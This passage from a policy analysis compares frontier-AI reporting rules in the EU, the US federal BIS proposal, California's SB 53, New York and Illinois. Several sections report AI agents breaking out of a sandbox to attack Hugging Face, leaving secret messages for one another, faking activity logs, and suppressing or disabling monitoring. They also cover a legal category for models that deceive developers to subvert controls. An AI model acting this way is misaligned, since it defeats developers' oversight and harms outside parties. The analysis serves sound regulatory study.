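Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and how they act on the advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, based on Virkkunen's later remarks, that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Separate questions dealt with copyright and with companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

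Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests, while Borak's spokesman applied that figure to both the copyright and safety requests. Either way, the number of companies that received safety questions isn't public. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55.

The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. On 9 October, Virkkunen said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese companies, according to finanzen.at's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin relayed but could not verify.

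A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information the Commission wants and a deadline. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company, Euractiv reported. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It was already building secure test environments for this by mid-September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

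### The follow-up in November

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents, asking how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were behind them. Virkkunen described the questions to journalists in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that the companies had answered the earlier requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. She mentioned a formal investigation only as a possible next step.

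Any investigation would have to address whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes testing. The exemption covers only models that aren't yet on the market, so this argument seems weaker where a company was testing a model it already sold. Signatories of the Code would also have difficulty relying on the exemption, since they promised to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, not the Code.

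### How much the AI Office already knew

The requests are some evidence of how much the AI Office had learned from the earlier filings. Any conclusion is an inference, because neither the filings nor the full requests are public.

The notices can't have contained answers to the August questions, but the Model Reports should have contained answers to many of them. In those reports, signatories have to describe their security measures and the access they gave outside evaluators. Monitoring after release is less well covered, because the framework need only describe the company's processes in general terms.

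Some recipients may never have filed a Model Report, either because they hadn't signed the Code or because their older models still have extra time to comply. Others may have filed reports that lacked detail. The AI Office may also have already had the information but wanted it in a formal answer, which could bring a fine if false. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests left out some providers because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them, which suggests the Commission was filling particular gaps.

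The evidence is stronger for incidents. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had sent incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies themselves don't always know what their agents are doing. The Code's deadlines can't solve that problem, because they start only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The Code also doesn't require a regular count of incidents, so the AI Office has to compile one from individual reports. It has limited staff for this. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect.

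## United States: reports to the Commerce Department, 2023 to 2025

The US government asked for reports based on training compute before the EU did. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect them from the developers of the largest models. The department sent one mandatory survey and proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order before that system took effect. Developers no longer have to file any of the reports described in this section.

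### The order of October 2023

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports "on an ongoing basis". An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it. Section 4.2 covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". These were large, broadly useful models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

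That definition is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order used compute until the department set its own criteria. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold was lower presumably because even a fairly small biological model could help someone design a pathogen. The 50,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass 10^23 in a little over an hour.

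Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the government's standards agency issued guidance on these tests, the order itself listed the subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

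The order was based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence. Section 705 of the act allows the government to demand information from companies. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), a legal analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, describes the section as the basis for one-off studies of particular industries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs those studies, had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

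### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS issued the mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said that companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model", according to a WIRED article reproduced on the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's website. She didn't say what the government might do with the reports.

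Section 4.2 only required companies to supply information, and didn't give the Commerce Department power to approve models or stop their release. Ben Buchanan, the White House's AI adviser, described a more ambitious goal in an Associated Press report reprinted by Carrier Management (2024), saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public".

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (29 January 2024) said that companies now had to share this information, but didn't mention a survey. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* connected the announcement to the survey only after BIS had given the survey's date in its September proposal.

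Little of what companies reported is public. By October 2024, they had reported red-team results, large clusters they possessed, and plans to train powerful models, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). BIS didn't say in its proposal how many companies had responded or what it had learned.

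In a comment on that proposal, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade group, wrote that the survey collected a set of benchmarks on models' general performance and asked about tests for dangerous capabilities. The group also wanted BIS to focus less on the idea of a "pause" in development and to recognise that outside evaluators usually can't decide whether a model is fit to release. These requests suggest that the survey asked about pauses and about outside evaluators' role in release decisions, though SIIA didn't quote it.

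### The proposal of September 2024

Under the existing rules, nobody had to respond until BIS issued a survey, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains. A single survey couldn't provide ongoing reports, so BIS proposed a new section that would have made reporting automatic. The Federal Register (2024) published the proposal on 11 September, with comments due by 11 October.

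The proposal applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. It also covered universities and non-profits. A foreign company that trained its models abroad would generally not have had to report.

A developer would have had to notify BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. BIS left the lower threshold for biological models to a separate survey. It defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but applied the threshold to "any AI model training run" and didn't say whether to add up successive runs on the same model. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would have exceeded the threshold in total but not in either run. The Computer & Communications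 Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade group, complained that the definition was unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that didn't count.

BIS would have required companies to email notices on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A notice on 15 April, for instance, would have listed the activities a company planned until 15 October. In its introduction to the rule, BIS said that companies would also report what they had done in the previous quarter, but the proposed paragraph on notices mentioned only planned activities.

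The notice would have been short, because BIS would have asked for the details afterward. The company would have had 30 calendar days to answer BIS's questions, and 14 days to correct a notice or answers that BIS found incomplete. If BIS asked it to clarify its answers, it would have had seven days to respond, though it could have requested more time. BIS set no deadline for sending its questions.

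The questions had to cover at least:

- current and planned work on training or producing dual-use foundation models, and the physical and cyber security of the training process
- who owned and possessed the model weights (another name for its parameters), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives
- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that concerned national security

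BIS could also ask about other subjects, so it could have changed its questions as models changed without first changing the rule. Bullock thought this flexibility was one of the proposal's main strengths. In a comment he summarises, OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

After a company gave BIS notice of a training run, it had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report, even if the run had ended. If it gave notice on 15 April 2025 and did nothing else it had to report, its last confirmation would have been due on 15 January 2027. Failing to meet these duties could have led to civil or criminal penalties, according to Bullock.

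### The separate trigger for computing clusters

The proposal would also have required a notice from anyone who acquired, developed or came into possession of a computing cluster above a certain size, or planned to within six months, even if they trained no models. This would have included cloud companies that rent their chips to AI developers.

The cluster test used speed, unlike the test for models. The machines needed a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training and had to be connected at more than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster needed about 101,000 H100 chips to qualify, based on the chip's peak of 989 trillion operations per second. BIS didn't specify a number format, and the chip is roughly twice as fast in a less precise format, which would have reduced the figure to about 51,000.

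The 50,000 chips in the earlier example would have fallen just short of even that lower figure. Their owner would have owed no notice for the cluster, while a developer that used them for the 1.2 × 10^26 run would have owed one for the run. A cluster exactly at the limit could perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days at 50% utilisation:

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.5) = 2 × 10^6 seconds

The 2023 order's definition required a connection speed of 100 gigabits per second and covered only machines in a single data centre. BIS raised the speed and dropped the single-site condition, so its version could have included a cluster spread over several buildings if the connections between them were fast enough.

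The proposed list of question topics covered models and their developers. It left out the location and total computing power of clusters, which the order required the department to collect, so BIS would have had to add those questions itself.

### What advance notice would have told the government

By asking about plans, the government would have learned of large training runs earlier than under a rule triggered by crossing the threshold. If the 56-day example run began on 1 September, it would pass 10^26 operations around 17 October, nine days before it ended. If the rule required notice within two weeks of crossing, the developer could wait until 31 October, when the model was already trained.

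Under the BIS proposal, a developer that had planned the run by 15 July would have reported it that day, 48 days before training began and three months before the model crossed the threshold. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 August, the answers would have been due on 31 August, so the government would have known how the company meant to protect the weights before training began. A developer that had planned the run by 15 April would have reported it four and a half months before the start.

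The EU's two-week notice can also fall due before training, but it needs to contain little more than a compute estimate. BIS would have collected every covered company's plans for training and for large clusters on the same dates. It could have compared them and seen, for example, that several companies were preparing much larger runs for the same autumn. It would also have learned of runs that companies later cancelled, which never cross a threshold.

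A run could start and finish between quarterly notices, though. If a developer decided on the same 56-day run on 16 July and started it two days later, training would finish on 11 September, more than a month before the next notice. The proposed text was unclear about whether that notice had to include a completed run. BIS also didn't define how firm a plan had to be, so a company could have argued that it was still considering several options. The EU has much the same problem in deciding when a provider "knows" that a model will meet the threshold.

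### Was the burden too great?

BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Trade groups divided 5,000 by 15 to get about 333 hours per company, and said this was far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) pointed out that each report would need work from the teams responsible for chips, models, testing, business forecasts and legal advice. The Chamber asked for annual reports. SIIA and CCIA would have accepted two a year, and CCIA wanted 60 days to answer questions. According to Bullock, Anthropic also asked for two reports a year and more time to answer questions.

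BIS never published a final rule responding to these comments, so the proposal has to serve as the source for its reasoning. BIS argued there that quarterly reports would give the government timely information and that fixed dates would help companies plan. It also noted that all the affected companies were well-resourced technology firms, and that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

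The Chamber called 333 hours the most BIS expected each company to spend, but that figure assumes 15 companies, and with ten it would be 500. Even so, the burden looks modest for a company that can afford such a run. Ten times as many hours would take about two full-time employees. The complaint about repetition was stronger. CCIA and the Chamber couldn't tell whether a company had to describe the same cluster again every quarter. BIS had said that companies with no changes could send a simple notification, but the proposed rule didn't clearly allow this for a cluster still in use.

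Others thought BIS was asking for too little. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) argued that a dangerous capability could emerge within days and go unreported until the next quarter. He wanted companies to report unexpected capabilities within a week. He also asked for the raw data from red-team tests, because averages can hide a single alarming result, and for a confidential channel for employees to contact BIS directly. He proposed a register of large collections of chips to help BIS check companies' reports.

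### Could BIS keep the reports safe?

The reports would have put several rival companies' training plans and security arrangements in one government office. SIIA thought email was a poor way to send such information, because encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email offers little protection if an attacker can read the inbox. Trade groups also asked BIS to state that the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

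BIS agreed that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It said it would treat reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids their disclosure unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. This confidentiality largely addresses the concern about information requests, but not the concern about hackers. However, the proposal required email for the notices but not for the detailed answers, so BIS could still have chosen a more secure system for the answers.

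### Did the law allow it?

The broadest objection was that Biden should not have used the Defense Production Act to require these reports. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called this a misuse of emergency powers, arguing that AI was not an emergency. It also objected to reports that would continue indefinitely and asked BIS to withdraw the proposal. Several prominent Republicans had criticised the 2023 order on similar grounds.

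BIS based its case on the defence industry, arguing that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and security software already used AI and would need the most advanced models to remain competitive. It said the government therefore had to know which companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable, and how well their developers protected them from attack. The government also had to prepare for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons. BIS wrote that the reports would help the government decide whether to stimulate the development of particular models. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* interpreted this as a hint of possible funding.

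Bullock accepted that permanent reporting was a new use of section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but thought it lawful because the section is broadly worded, nothing in the Act limits surveys to a single occasion, and Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include critical infrastructure and homeland security. He also doubted that anyone would sue. A challenge would probably have had to come from a company required to report, and none of the leading developers that commented had objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

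His argument from the text is strong, but it doesn't settle whether a president should use a defence law to create a permanent system of AI oversight. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reports and urged Congress to authorise them explicitly. A statute would have settled the dispute about authority and made the reports harder for the next president to end.

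### The revocation of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

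The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in place. BIS also cited a 2012 order as the source of its power to conduct industry surveys. BIS could therefore still have sent AI companies another one-off survey in January 2025 if the new administration had wanted one.

BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal, although the evidence is incomplete. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as not finalised, but that entry relies on a copy from November 2024, before the change of government. A formal withdrawal would have made little practical difference to developers, because a proposed rule doesn't bind anyone and the first quarterly notice never fell due.

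## California: published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came into force on 1 January 2026, almost a year after the federal scheme lapsed. It requires developers to publish documents on how they manage risk and to send confidential reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). It doesn't require them to tell anyone that a training run has crossed the compute threshold or is about to. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and a federal draft bill borrows SB 53's definitions.

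### Which developers it covers

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations. Integer and floating-point operations both count, according to the text in AGORA. The total also includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model, although neither stage would qualify alone.

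The statute doesn't mention synthetic data, failed experiments or how accurate an estimate must be, all of which the European Commission covers in its guidelines. A Californian developer near the threshold has to decide for itself whether to count the compute it used to generate training data.

The rule is also unclear about companies that build on someone else's model. Because the compute total includes the original training run, even light fine-tuning of an open frontier model seems to produce another frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute, so the company doing the fine-tuning probably isn't one.

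Some duties apply to every frontier developer. Others apply only to large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must add risk summaries | Before or when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Cal OES |
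| Urgent disclosure | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES |

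### The frontier AI framework

The framework covers catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

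A large frontier developer must describe how it approaches:

- setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards, and reviewing them before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using outside assessors, and following national, international and industry standards
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
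- identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them
- managing the risks of its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
- making sure that staff follow the framework, updating it, and deciding when a change to a model is substantial enough to need a new transparency report

The developer must then follow the framework it has written, but California sets no standard for how strict that framework has to be. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers only have to state whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a company that promises little can easily comply.

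A company can also change its promises without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned voluntary promises to pause development at certain red lines.

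When legislators passed SB 53, they found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the law mainly made publication compulsory and the frameworks' promises binding. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are, is the one that has caused a public dispute so far. Developers publish frameworks on their own websites and don't have to file them with the state, so the law creates no official list of who has one.

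### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a report with its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear in ordinary product documentation. Developers don't have to include training compute, so a reader can infer from the report that a model probably exceeded 10^26 operations but not by how much.

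In their transparency reports, large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can put this information in a system card, the longer technical document that many developers publish with a new model.

If the 56-day example run begins on 1 September and the developer puts the model on sale on 1 December, the transparency report is due by that day, about six weeks after the run crosses 10^26 operations. The public can read the Californian report immediately, unlike the EU's Model Report. But California's officials don't receive an unredacted version, so they may know no more about the model than the public does.

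### Risks from internal use

A developer does not have to issue a transparency report while it uses a model only in-house. However, large developers must send Cal OES summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, which give the state some information about this period.

The provision doesn't specify what a summary must contain. It also doesn't require the developer to make an assessment, although the developer's framework must explain how it assesses these risks. A company that commits in its framework to quarterly assessments would have to carry them out, while one with a vaguer framework might have little to send.

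This is the only routine report from which California could learn about a model before its release, but it might still arrive afterwards. If the developer of the example model started using it in-house in early November and its next summary was due on 31 December, the model could have been on sale for a month before Cal OES received anything about its internal use. Only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and the public can't get them through a records request.

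### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

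The last of these doesn't apply if the deception happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it. It is also the only one that doesn't require actual harm. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to report it to California only if the theft led to an injury. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer would have to report the theft within five days even if no one was injured.

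In an incident report, Cal OES must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES doesn't have to review their reports.

The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, but the Act doesn't define discovery. In February 2026, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advised company lawyers to adopt their own definition. The duty to report had already begun by then, but Cal OES had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out interim contact details.

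Cal OES can let developers follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of California's. It may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has requirements substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal standard doesn't need to provide for any report to California. A developer must tell Cal OES that it intends to use this option, and from then on a breach of the federal standard is also a breach of SB 53. The option covers only incident reports, so the developer must still publish its framework and transparency reports and send its internal-use summaries.

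Cal OES had little to designate in September 2026. The governor's office said that month that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

### Redactions and penalties

Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The Attorney General could therefore ask for it in an investigation.

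Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million. The Californian penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must publish transparency reports and report incidents but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't.

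The Act's whistleblower rules also apply to smaller frontier developers. They may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees can sue over retaliation. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company and update them every month on any investigation.

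### The state's own reports

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report each year to the Legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both must aggregate and anonymise the information. If there have been only one or two incidents, the report may contain very little, since any detail could identify the company. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations on whom the law should cover start at the same time.

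Until then, the public has no official count of the incidents developers have reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a breach came five weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as sabotaging safety research or hiding its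 abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the framework requires those safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. It didn't believe that the model had this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

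The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, so the dispute has no official answer. SB 53's good-faith exemption might not help OpenAI much. It covers statements about risk and compliance, but the Midas Project mainly alleged that OpenAI failed to follow its framework. If a court accepted the group's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might reduce the penalty without excusing the breach. Developers that want to avoid such disputes have an incentive to write their frameworks in looser terms.

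### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

This seems right for three of the four kinds of incident, since there were no reports of injuries or of damage near $1 billion. The deception category is harder to rule out. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure how well its models could hack. KQED nevertheless reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. METR, a research nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, reported in late August that the agents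 had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like subverting the developer's monitoring, though someone would still have to decide whether it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow answered before METR published these findings.

If the attack was reportable, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered it. The company announced the incident on 21 July, so the latest plausible deadline is 5 August. But it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, and someone could argue that it should have discovered the attack sooner.

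On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. He alleged that the company had created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Press accounts of the complaint don't mention a claim under SB 53. The older laws may also offer him more of the remedies he wants, which include making OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident.

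The complaint also describes something that fits the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents appear to have been in use rather than under test, so the exclusion for evaluations probably would not apply. Reports to Cal OES are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

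The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta counted 80 known incidents, and that his office said the full scope was still unclear because OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions. In an August post, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

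### Trust but verify

The main defence of SB 53 is that governments don't yet know enough about AI to write detailed safety rules, and that a transparency law can produce the evidence they need. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) made this case in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, soon after the governor signed the bill. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the law's implementation by 13 writers led by Singer, developed it further. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious risks. California therefore trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims.

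The law has been in force for most of a year, but the study lists many questions California still has to settle, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the answers. One writer now works at Cal OES, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI.

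Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect a developer or demand its records. The first year mostly bears out the criticism. In February, an outside group spotted the possible breach by comparing two documents OpenAI had published, which is at least evidence that publication can work. But the public learned about the Hugging Face attack from the companies involved, not from a report under SB 53, and the Attorney General had to use his general investigative powers to ask for more information.

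The state may not know that a large training run is under way. If a start-up with plenty of investment and almost no revenue begins the example run on 1 September, it becomes a frontier developer that day and crosses 10^26 operations around 17 October. It doesn't have to provide a framework or summaries of internal use. If it releases the model on 1 December, its transparency report may be the first sign that SB 53 applies to it. If it keeps the model in-house, the state may hear nothing unless a critical safety incident occurs and the start-up reports it. The start-up can't be fined for failing to file that report.

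Defenders could reply that the few companies able to afford such runs are mostly well known, and that the law is meant to reveal how they manage risk, not to track their projects. That is a reasonable answer for OpenAI or Anthropic, which officials already watch closely, but a weaker one for a newcomer. It also depends on little going wrong before release, and OpenAI was still testing one of the models in the Hugging Face attack and had not released it.

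California may soon require more of developers. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a wider definition of critical safety incidents. The resulting report, published on 16 November, proposes that licensed outside organisations assess models throughout their development and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also proposes shortening the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

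The new recommendations have no legal force unless legislators, who return on 7 December, enact them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that two bills Newsom signed in September regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. Press summaries of the new recommendations don't mention notifying the state of large training runs. Compulsory assessment during development could serve much the same purpose, because an assessor would know about the run and could tell the state, but only if the state already knew which companies needed an assessor.

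## New York and Illinois: registration, faster incident reports and audits

New York and Illinois copied California's compute threshold, revenue test and much of its wording, but changed what developers have to do. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York requires large frontier developers to register and cuts the deadline for incident reports from California's 15 days to 72 hours. Illinois adopted both changes and added a yearly independent audit starting in 2028.

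### How New York's law came to resemble California's

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53, was quite different. It covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, and it addressed harms such as 100 or more deaths, according to a comparison published by Mondaq.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

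The amended text from the New York State Senate repeats California's main definitions almost word for word. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a company based elsewhere must comply if it offers its model there. Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt when they do academic research.

New York's frontier AI framework covers the same subjects as California's, with one change of wording. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, rather than how it "approaches" it. A vague description that satisfies California's law might therefore fall short in New York. Most companies will presumably publish one framework for every state, so New York's wording would determine how detailed it has to be.

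### Registering in New York

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the scheme's running costs. It files the statement with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT's online portal opened on 10 November 2026, Infobae reports.

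The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three people officials can contact, and its owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50% or more.

None of the listed items concerns training compute or individual models, though DIGIT can ask for more information on its form. Registration therefore shows that a company has passed both the compute and revenue thresholds, but not when it passed them or whether it is about to start another large run.

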